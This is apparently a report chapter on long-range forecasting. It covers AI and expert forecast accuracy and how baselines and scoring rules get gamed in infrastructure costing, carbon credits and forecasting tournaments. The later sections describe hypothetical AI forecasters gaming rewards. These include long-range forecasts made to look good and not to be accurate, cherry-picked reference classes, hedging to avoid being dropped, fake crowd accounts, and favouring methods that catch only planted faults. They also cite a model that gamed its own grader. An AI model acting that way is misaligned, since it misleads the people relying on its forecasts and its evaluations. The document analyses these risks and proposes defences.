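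The most worrying evidence concerns quantities whose growth accelerates and may then suddenly stop. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models for a range of possible values, then compared each model's accuracy with its general ability on other benchmarks. More capable models tended to forecast better at short horizons but worse at long ones. In the strategy game Freeciv, the correlation between ability and accuracy was 0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 at the longest. In records of American measles outbreaks from 1928 to 1962, it fell from 0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at 20 weeks.

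The more capable models were better at recognizing rapid growth, but they extended it too confidently. Their 90th percentiles, the values they gave the outcome only a 10% chance of exceeding, were far too high when the growth stopped. To isolate the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated epidemics that grew exponentially before a public-health measure reversed them. More capable models did worse on these (a correlation of −0.62) but better when the growth was linear (0.61), even though it ended in the same kind of fall.

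A yes-or-no question can easily miss this failure. Suppose two models both give a 40% chance that an outbreak will exceed 1,000 cases. One has a 90th percentile of 5,000 cases and the other has one of 5 million. If there are 800 cases, both get a Brier score of 0.16. To tell them apart, the researchers used the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold:

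CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − o(z))² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the result will be at most z, and o(z) is 1 if it was and 0 otherwise. The second model does far worse on this score. More capable models did better on Freeciv's yes-or-no questions and worse on the matching questions about quantities at long horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about ranges to ForecastBench in fall 2026.

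More capable models also did worse on American house prices 36 months ahead and on hyperinflation one to four years ahead. However, the researchers chose those episodes because the growth had ended, so these cases don't show how often such failures happen. The measles data are better evidence because the study included every usable season. Influenza, which grew less explosively, showed no clear effect.

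The models usually received only unlabelled numbers. Telling them that the measles figures described a communicable disease weakened the negative correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. Naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation, although models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. Claude Opus 4.6's output mentioned that a currency reform might stabilize Brazilian prices, but its median forecasts followed the trend and were about seven million times too high.

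The nuclear question doesn't involve a growth curve, so this failure may not affect it, but it could affect a forecast of passenger numbers on a new railway in a fast-growing city. The ministry and the transport department can't assume that the system with the best three-month record will also be best at longer horizons on every kind of question.

### Experts' forecasts over 25 years

The closest human evidence on the nuclear question comes from forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. He and his colleagues could not score all the 25-year forecasts until 2022. The 1988 group had 13 forecasters, including four experts on nuclear proliferation. The 1997 group had 34, including 11 experts on proliferation and nine on border changes or secession. The others were well-educated generalists or specialists in other subjects.

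In each year, the forecasters considered 21 possible new nuclear powers, mostly countries such as Pakistan, Iran, Japan and Brazil. They estimated the chance that each would officially declare it had nuclear weapons, backed by a verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. India counted as a change in 1998 because, despite its 1974 test, it hadn't declared itself a nuclear-armed state until then. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether countries' borders would change through secession, force or negotiation.

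The base-rate forecast in this table gives every country the share of changes that actually occurred. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so this baseline is hard to beat.

| Brier scores | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear: non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
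| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Proliferation experts kept a clear advantage over non-experts for 25 years. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the changes that occurred within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Border experts had no advantage at any horizon, and error grew about 2.5 times as fast on border questions as on nuclear ones. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the requirements for building a bomb are better understood than the causes of border changes.

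The scores rose partly because the events became more common as the period lengthened. The proliferation experts' error was about two-thirds lower than that of a base-rate forecast at 10 years, and half lower at 25. Their skill lasted surprisingly well, given that they spent only about a minute on each country.

The evidence is thin, though. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea produced positive outcomes. The researchers counted the same country several times across horizons and years, so their test for the experts' advantage (p < 0.001) treats these cases as more independent than they were. They also chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. The probability scale had steps of 10 percentage points, so forecasters had to round small risks, and 65% of all answers were zero.

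The study also mainly measured whether forecasters could tell likely countries from unlikely ones, while the ministry's question is whether at least one country will test. An expert could rank the countries perfectly and still be wrong about that probability.

To extend the results past 25 years, Tetlock and colleagues fitted a different curve:

Brier score = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/α)^(−β))

where α and β set how quickly error grows with the horizon t. According to this curve, the proliferation experts would still beat a forecaster who always says 50% after 100 years, while both groups would lose their advantage on borders soon after 50. But beating 50% is easy when most events don't happen. Even a forecast of no change scored 0.12 on the nuclear questions at 25 years. The curve can't show whether the experts would still beat the base rate.

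The 1997 group also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation experts put the risk at 5% over 10 years and 11% over 25, compared with 13% and 18% for the others. No such attack occurred, so the experts scored better. Over 100 years, however, the experts gave 40% and the others gave 42%, so favoring the experts for their better record would hardly change the forecast through 2097.

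The experts' better record on nuclear war also depended on no such war happening. If one had begun by 2007, their average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

### The first results of the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute designed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly to test whether short-run accuracy is a guide to long-run judgment. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months in 2022 answering short-, medium- and long-run forecasting questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and trying to persuade one another.

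By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, as the institute reported in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability they assigned to what happened:

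| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

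Overall, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Yet individual participants failed to beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or slow trends that continued, which suited both rules. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. The imaginary system should therefore have to beat both rules at three months before anyone treats its record as evidence of skill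 at ten years.

The institute then compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate forecasters were, as a group, about as worried as the rest.

The short-run results therefore don't help choose between people who think the risks are high and people who think they are low. They also don't show that skill fails to carry over, because nobody yet knows how accurate the forecasts for 2100 are. Suppose the true risk is 3%, and every skilled forecaster says 3%, while half of the unskilled ones say 1% and half say 5%. Short-run accuracy and estimated risk would have a correlation of zero, even though skill carried over perfectly. An evaluator could check whether the more accurate forecasters' estimates were closer together, but that agreement might only reflect a shared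 bias.

The study could also have missed a modest relationship. Scores on 38 questions depend a lot on luck. If lasting skill explained 30% of the differences between participants' scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.16 (0.3 × √0.3). With 169 people, chance alone can easily produce a correlation anywhere from −0.15 to 0.15.

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute will then be able to compare accuracy over about three years with accuracy over eight. That would directly test whether skill lasts, but only for human forecasters.

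### Why an AI's record may carry over less well

A person who forecasts carefully at three months will probably use much the same habits at ten years. Arun's case for recursive forecasting is that an AI system may not do the same, because its developer can quickly reward short-range forecasts for accuracy but long-range ones only for looking good. If the system aims to get rewards soon after answering, it has no reason to make its long-range forecasts accurate, even when it could.

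This would make the usual curve misleading. Accuracy might decline gradually up to the longest horizon the developer checked, then drop sharply, and no amount of earlier data would reveal the drop. In Arun's invented example, the system's long-range reasoning is more polished and less hedged than its short-range reasoning. The system also gets wrong some intermediate events that its short-range record suggests it could have predicted.

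The argument assumes that the developer rewards long forecasts for looking good and that the system learns to treat them differently from short ones. A developer might instead train the system only on forecasts with known outcomes. The system could then learn habits that help at any horizon, such as starting from base rates and considering how a forecast could be wrong. People can also learn to impress rather than to be accurate, since a commentator may become famous for a bold prediction long before anyone can check it.

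No experiment has yet shown an AI system that, for this reason, gives accurate short-range forecasts but merely impressive long-range ones. There is some evidence for parts of the argument. Goel and colleagues trained a model to write research plans, and it kept scoring well with its own grader after it had stopped improving by a stronger grader's standards, though that study didn't involve forecasting.

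*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) reports results that would fit Arun's argument. Two models trained to forecast stock prices scored higher at short horizons than at long ones (49.3 against 43.7 for the smaller model, and 56.4 against 52.3 for the larger). GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model without that training, scored 48.9 at short horizons and 57.4 at long ones, the best long-range result of the three. This comparison is only suggestive, because GLM-5.3 also differs from the other two models in other ways. The failures that Merrill and colleagues found have a different explanation, since those models seem to have relied too heavily on growth trends rather than tried to impress anyone.

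A developer could test the argument directly by training two copies of a model on past questions. Outcomes would determine the first copy's rewards for forecasts up to 30 days ahead, and a grader would judge its longer forecasts by their reasoning. Outcomes would determine the second copy's rewards for forecasts up to six months ahead. If the first copy did much worse than the second on new six-month questions but equally well on 30-day ones, the quick rewards would probably be the cause. The developer could then try recursive forecasting as a remedy.

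The foreign ministry can't retrain the system, but it can ask the developer for the longest forecast horizon used in training, then ask the system closely matched questions with horizons shorter and longer than that. It can also compare the steps in the ten-year forecast with the system's short-range answers. If the forecast's explanation relies on a country expelling nuclear inspectors by March 2027, but the system gives that event a 2% chance when asked separately, the ministry should put little trust in the explanation, however persuasive it sounds.

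## How baselines get gamed and what protects them

The foreign ministry may choose an AI system by comparing its record with a baseline, and the transport department may approve a railway because its corrected cost looks affordable. Once money depends on such a comparison, a developer or planner can gain either by improving the forecast or by making the baseline easier to beat.

The second way is often easier. The three nuclear baselines built from past tests were 18%, 43% and 62%. If no new country conducts a nuclear test by the end of 2036, the system's 12% forecast will have a skill score of 0.56 against the lowest baseline and 0.96 against the highest. A developer who can choose the baseline can therefore raise the score from 0.56 to 0.96 without changing the forecast. Long horizons make this more tempting, because the developer will probably have been paid years before anyone can check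 the result.

### Costs that planners understate on purpose

The best-documented cases come from transport. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) studied 258 projects worth $90 billion and concluded that honest error couldn't explain the underestimates and that lying was the best explanation. But overruns alone can't show what a planner was thinking, so interviews are more direct evidence.

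*Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes two sets of interviews. In Britain, a local planner said that planners often know a budget is too low, but that politicians don't want to hear it because high costs reduce the chance of national funding. In the United States, the planning scholar Martin Wachs spoke to a young planner who had estimated that a light-rail extension would carry 2,000 to 3,000 passengers a day. An elected official wanted a forecast of 12,000 to 15,000 to justify a federal grant. When the planner refused to change the figure, the official asked for someone else to do it.

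In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2021) retells a consultant's story of asking an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

These accounts show that some planners deliberately understate costs, but not how many do. The people interviewed weren't a random sample, and someone whose forecast failed may prefer to blame a politician. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* argues that optimism can't be the main cause, since a whole profession would hardly repeat an innocent mistake for 70 years. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo had already challenged that reasoning in a 2003 exchange with Flyvbjerg, where they doubted that even experts reliably learn from their own and other people's mistakes.

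Flyvbjerg later arranged for Kahneman to interview officials who plan large infrastructure around New York. Afterwards, according to Flyvbjerg, the two agreed that both causes matter but deliberate distortion is likely to dominate when the stakes and political pressure are high. The stakes and pressure would usually both be high for a £2.0 billion railway.

### Whether past overruns can correct a deliberate error

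Flyvbjerg and Kahneman still disagreed about the remedy. Flyvbjerg wrote in 2006 that reference class forecasting has low potential where planners distort their figures on purpose. Cities compete for the same national funds, so a city that alone corrected its forecast would lose out. Kahneman told Park in 2015 that the method should reduce deliberate errors as well as innocent ones, because it relies directly on what past projects cost. Park agrees with Kahneman and cites the fall in British overruns after the government adopted the method, though that comparison is weak.

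Flyvbjerg and Kahneman disagree less than it seems. Flyvbjerg asked whether planners would willingly use the method, while Kahneman assumed that an independent agency would do the checking. Flyvbjerg also wanted independent reviewers, along with rewards for accurate forecasts and penalties for misleading ones. Both could be right if the transport department applies the uplift instead of the railway's promoter.

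Even then, the uplift is right only if planners keep understating costs by about as much as those in the reference class did. Park relays an objection from Stephen Jenner, a writer on project management, that planners may become more optimistic once they know someone will adjust their forecasts. Cantarelli and colleagues cite several studies warning that sponsors may submit low estimates because they expect an uplift to increase the budget later.

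Suppose an honest estimate of the imaginary railway's base cost is £2 billion. The 60% uplift raises it to £3.2 billion, but the department won't spend more than £2.8 billion. If the planner submits £1.75 billion instead, the uplift raises it to £2.8 billion and the project goes ahead.

This also harms later projects. If every planner reduced their estimates by the same eighth, the uplift needed for 80% certainty would rise from 60% to about 83% (1.60 ÷ 0.875 − 1). An honest £2.0 billion estimate would then become £3.66 billion, and the honest planner would probably lose to a dishonest one. The department couldn't calculate the new uplift until the railways were finished, by which time planners might have cut their estimates further. This effect is plausible but has not yet been measured.

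Park also reports the opposite worry. Graham Winch, who studies construction management, fears that managers may spend a generous budget just because it is available. Flyvbjerg accepts this risk and recommends tight contracts and continued pressure on costs. With a budget of £3.20 billion and an even chance that the railway will cost no more than £2.38 billion, at least £820 million should be left over about half the time. If managers spend it on grander stations, the recorded cost will be £3.20 billion, and the next uplift calculated from such records will seem to confirm that railways need large reserves.

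It is hard to tell from a project's accounts whether this has happened, because a project that ran into real trouble would also have spent its reserve.

### Baselines for what would have happened anyway

A railway eventually has a final cost, but some baselines describe a world that nobody will ever observe. Companies that protect forests sell carbon credits based on the clearing they say they have prevented:

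Credits = (baseline clearing − actual clearing) × carbon per hectare

Suppose the baseline is that 1,000 hectares of forest would be lost without the project, and 300 are lost with it. The company sells credits for saving 700 hectares. If only 350 hectares would actually have been lost without the project, the project saved 50, and about 93% of the credits represent no benefit to the climate.

A team led by Thales West tested such baselines in 2020. They compared voluntary projects in the Brazilian Amazon with combinations of unprotected areas that had similar histories of clearing. The projects' baselines consistently predicted more clearing than occurred in the comparison areas. In 2023, West and colleagues extended the work to 26 projects in six countries. Most hadn't significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had reduced it by much less than they claimed. Other researchers dispute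 the choice of comparison areas and the data on forest loss.

An inflated baseline can be an honest mistake. Part of the gap arose because deforestation fell across the Brazilian Amazon in the projects' early years, which developers might not have foreseen. But developers usually drew up their own baselines under a certifier's rules, and a higher baseline earned them more credits, so they had little reason to look hard for evidence that clearing would slow even without the projects.

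In 2025, the US Congress could choose between two baselines for measuring a tax bill's effect on deficits. Tax cuts passed in 2017 were due to expire at the end of the year, and the One Big Beautiful Bill Act would extend most of them. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, compared the Senate's version with both baselines. The bill added about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years relative to current law, under which the cuts would expire, but reduced deficits by about $0.5 trillion relative to current policy, under which the cuts would continue. The Senate's majority used the current-policy baseline, which made it easier to satisfy a rule against increasing deficits in later decades.

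Both baselines are reasonable, but switching between them can hide costs. A current-law baseline compares future taxes with what the law already provides, and a current-policy baseline compares them with what people pay now. In 2017, Congress measured the original tax cuts against current law, so giving them an expiry date made them look cheaper. It later measured the extension against current policy, which made continuing the cuts look free. As a result, most of the cost of continuing them after 2025 appeared in neither of the totals Congress relied on.

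### Tournament rules that reward misreporting

A scoring rule can also encourage misreporting when nobody has manipulated the baseline. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proves that the rule then used on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, wasn't proper. The site averaged each forecaster's Brier scores over the days a question was open. If an event happened early, the question closed and the average covered only the days until then, so early forecasts counted for much more when the answer was an early Yes.

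In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks. If it doesn't, the question stays open for the rest of the year and resolves No. A forecaster reports p for the first two weeks and 0 afterwards. The expected score is

0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2 ÷ 52) × p²

A Yes is scored on the first two weeks alone, while for a No those weeks are only 2 of 52. The expression is lowest at

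p = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 2 ÷ 52) = 74%

A forecaster who honestly reports 10% can expect a score of 0.081 (lower is better), while one who reports 74% instead can expect 0.026. The distortion can be even larger. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question and can't happen later, the first-day report with the best expected score is about 88%.

The same rule would distort forecasts on the nuclear question. Suppose the system estimates a 12% chance of a first test within the ten years, equally likely in each year, and updates its forecast once a year. It would get the best expected score by reporting about 29% in the first year and moving gradually down to its actual estimate by the last. A ministry reading the first forecast would think the risk was more than twice as high as the system's own estimate.

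Sempere and Lawsen found some sign of this in real forecasts. Forecasts on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office started too high, as the rule would encourage. They don't think forecasters did this consciously, and one question is weak evidence. Good Judgment told them that it had raised the flaw during the American intelligence tournament in which its superforecasters became known, but other participants voted against correcting it. Sempere and Lawsen estimate that exploiting the rule might be worth 10% to 20% of the score, which is too little to explain the superforecasters' reported lead of 35% to 72% over other teams.

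The correction is to divide by the question's planned length instead of the time it was open. In the example, the first two weeks then count as 2 of 52 whatever happens, and the best report is 10%. The drawback is that a question closing after two weeks hardly affects anyone's score, even if it was the most important one of the year.

A proper scoring rule still doesn't stop forecasters from choosing easy questions. Sempere and Lawsen show that someone with an average Brier score of p(1 − p) should skip every question whose true probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if they know that probability exactly. If their average is 0.09, p is 10%, so they should skip the nuclear question if its true probability is 12%, because forecasting exactly 12% has an expected score of 0.106. Any forecast between 30% and 70% would worsen their average whatever the outcome.

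Adding up points instead of averaging them has the opposite effect. If forecasters earn points for beating the average person's score, copying the crowd's average forecast never loses them points, so they gain by doing it on every question. Lawsen and Sempere found that at least one of Metaculus' top ten forecasters at the time was less accurate per question than the crowd. When many forecasters copy the crowd, its forecast also responds more slowly to news.

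Prizes for the top few places encourage forecasters to gamble. In one simulation, a perfect forecaster competed against 30 others on five questions about quantities. Honest forecasts gave a 13.5% chance of finishing in the top three, and distorting the forecasts on two questions raised that to 17.3%. The exact gain is uncertain because the researchers picked the best of many distortions. The incentive was much weaker once a tournament had about ten questions.

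A simpler problem with long horizons is that a score may arrive too late for the forecaster to care about it. One highly ranked forecaster described this on a question about whether the US government would sue certain technology companies within four years. A Yes could bring many points soon, but a No would probably come only after five years, when the score would no longer matter to them. An AI developer that expects to replace its system next year has the same reason to care only about questions that might resolve early.

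### What AI forecasters might do

The clearest cases of gaming so far involve people, and the closest examples from AI are ambiguous. Models on ForecastBench do much better when given a market price, but using a good price is sensible forecasting and is a problem only if a buyer mistakes the result for independent judgment. Goel and colleagues' model learned to score well with its own grader, but it was writing research plans rather than forecasts.

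The other ways of gaming a baseline are predictions about AI, though people have already used some of them. An AI system can calculate hundreds of reference classes in a few minutes and present only the one that makes its answer look good. People do this more slowly. Flyvbjerg and Budzier report that the promoters of Edinburgh's tram classed it with road schemes and also compared it with seven light-rail lines, none of which had overrun by more than 25%. A system's developer could search for a weak baseline in the same way.

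Hedging towards the base rate is the safest strategy when a contract has a pass mark. Suppose the ministry will drop any system that scores worse than a 12% baseline on the nuclear question, and the system's own estimate is 30%. If it reports 30%, it will score worse than the baseline unless a country tests, so by that estimate it has a 70% chance of being dropped. It can avoid that risk by reporting 12%, but then the ministry pays for a forecast it already had.

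A forecaster who is compared with a crowd could manipulate the crowd's forecast. If ten people forecast 12% and a developer adds ten fake accounts that forecast 90%, the average rises to 51%. If no country tests, the crowd's Brier score is then 0.26 instead of 0.014, which makes the developer's own forecast of 12% look much better by comparison. Sempere and Lawsen describe this attack as a possibility, and AI agents would make the fake accounts much cheaper to run.

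A system might also influence the measurement. Arun imagines asking an AI which method for detecting misaligned AI will work best. The developers would judge the methods on test models in which they had planted faults, so the system would do best by recommending whichever method catches those faults, even if it misses real ones.

People have already tampered with the information that forecasters use. In 2017, an unknown firm published an apparently fake poll showing the musician Kid Rock leading a Michigan senator. On a betting site, the price of a bet on the senator's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before closing the day at 70. Anyone who had bet against the senator beforehand could have profited, though a political scientist who looked into the poll thought its creators mainly wanted attention.

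The hardest problem is a forecast that brings about its own outcome. In another of Arun's examples, several AI companies ask a system whether their competitors will remain cautious. The system predicts that most will speed up. Each company believes the forecast and speeds up to avoid falling behind, which makes the forecast come true.

Proper scoring rules don't prevent this, since they assume that the forecast leaves the event alone. Suppose investors read the system's published forecast, f, that a railway project will be cancelled, and the actual chance then becomes

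q = 0.1 + 0.8f

A forecast of 50% is the only one that matches the probability it produces, but its expected Brier score is 0.25. A forecast of 0% gives the railway a 10% chance of being built, and a forecast of 100% gives it a 90% chance. Both have a much better expected score of 0.10 (lower is better). A system trained on this score would therefore avoid the one accurate forecast, and its choice between the other two would largely determine whether anyone built the railway.

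### Defences and their costs

Each of these routes has at least a partial defence:

| Route | Evidence so far | Defence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understating costs | Planners' own accounts | Independent estimators price the plan again | The client pays for some of the work twice |
| Bidding low because of an uplift | Predicted | Compare unit prices and productivity with past projects too | Needs more detailed records |
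| Spending the reserve | Suspected | The finance ministry holds the reserve | Work may stop while managers ask for money |
| Inflating a carbon baseline | Observed, motives unclear | Set the baseline afterwards from similar forests | Investors can't know in advance how many credits they will get |
| Switching budget baselines | Observed | Use one baseline for both the original law and its extension | The fixed baseline may suit one of them badly |
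| Choosing a flattering class | Observed in people, predicted for AI | Fix the classes before seeing the forecast | Nobody can use a better class found later |
| Choosing easy questions | Incentive proved | The evaluator picks questions at random and requires all answers | Some answers will be of no use to anyone |
| Hedging towards the baseline | Predicted | Pay in proportion to a proper score, with no pass mark | The client must also pay for mediocre forecasts |
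| Copying a visible price | Observed, often legitimate | Collect a forecast before showing the price | The first forecast lacks useful information |
| Influencing the measurement | Fake polls by people, predicted for AI | A separate body keeps the data and checks a second source | Two sources cost more and may disagree |
| Self-fulfilling forecasts | Predicted | Keep some forecasts secret and reward only those | Secret forecasts can't guide decisions |

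The most widely useful defence is to give the baseline an independent owner, but that owner also needs the authority to set the figure and good records to base it on. In Edinburgh, the national transport agency told the tram's promoters that their 12% allowance for risk looked optimistic. The promoters replied that their contracts made the tram's risks different from those of an ordinary rail project, and the final plan allowed only 15%. Flyvbjerg and Budzier point out that outside reviewers can be optimistic too, and that several had examined the tram. The British Ministry of Defence has an independent service that assesses the cost of all its projects.

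Comparing a project's unit costs and productivity with those of past projects can make a low estimate harder to hide. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, recommends applying reference class forecasting to both, as well as to the total cost. A planner who cuts the railway's base cost by an eighth would then have to explain why its concrete is cheaper or its workers faster than on previous lines.

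Fixing the reference class in advance has a less obvious drawback. The department learns final costs only for the railways it approves, and *Naive Calibration* (Antler and Bachi, 2024) shows how this can make the department too cautious. The paper's model is about estimated revenue, but the logic is similar for costs. Suppose every project costs 0.4 and earns between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. Half of the earnings estimates are exactly right, and the other half are random numbers from the same range. Across all proposals, the estimates are right on average.

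A firm that builds only the projects with high estimates will find that they earn less than estimated on average, because some of those estimates were high by luck. If it subtracts the average shortfall from every new estimate, it becomes choosier, and the shortfall among the projects it still builds grows. It ends up subtracting 0.13 and requiring an estimate of at least 0.53. The best rule would be to build anything estimated above 0.30, because a project with that estimate earns 0.40 on average, just enough to justify building it. The firm therefore rejects almost a quarter of all proposals even though they are worth building. In this case, it would have done better with no correction.

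This is a theoretical result, and real cost estimates do seem too low more often than too high. But it gives the department a reason to also keep the estimates for rejected plans, and to use an independent second estimate to check how much of a low estimate was luck. Waiting for more finished railways wouldn't solve the problem, since it arises in the model even though the firm has unlimited data.

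Random sampling protects best against gaming when the evaluator draws the sample after the answers are in. The ministry could ask for forecasts on 1,000 questions and then pick 200 at random to resolve carefully. A system couldn't save its effort for the questions that count or skip the hard ones. Sempere and Lawsen suggest a milder version, in which anyone who skips a question gets the crowd's score for it. This doesn't force people to answer, but it gives no extra credit to a forecaster who answers before a crowd has formed.

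Using several baselines makes it harder to profit from manipulating one. The ministry can report the 12% forecast's skill score against all three nuclear baselines, instead of letting the developer quote only the highest score. But the ministry still has to decide how to use the three scores to award the contract. Similarly, publishing two totals for the tax bill informed readers but didn't stop the Senate's majority from choosing which one would count.

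A later audit can discourage lying if planners expect to still have something at stake when it happens. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) recommends rewards, financial or otherwise, for planners who propose realistic estimates. Flyvbjerg suggests that authorities also consider professional and even criminal penalties for people who consistently produce misleading forecasts. There is some evidence that having money at stake helps. Park cites an older British review in which conventionally financed projects overran by 46 percentage points more than privately financed ones. But the review included only 11 privately financed projects, and these may have overrun less because the contractors charged more from the start.

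Penalties can also punish honest planners for bad luck. A planner whose budgets are meant to be sufficient 80% of the time should go over on about four projects in 20. If the department penalizes anyone with eight or more overruns in 20, it will wrongly punish about 3% of honest planners, assuming the overruns are independent. It will catch only about 58% of planners whose budgets really fail 40% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also punish more honest planners.

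Twenty railways would take decades to finish. For an AI system, the department could hold back part of the developer's fee and release it as smaller projects planned by the same system are completed. Small developers may not be able to wait for the money, so this defence would favour large companies. The department would also have to stop the developer from choosing which projects count.
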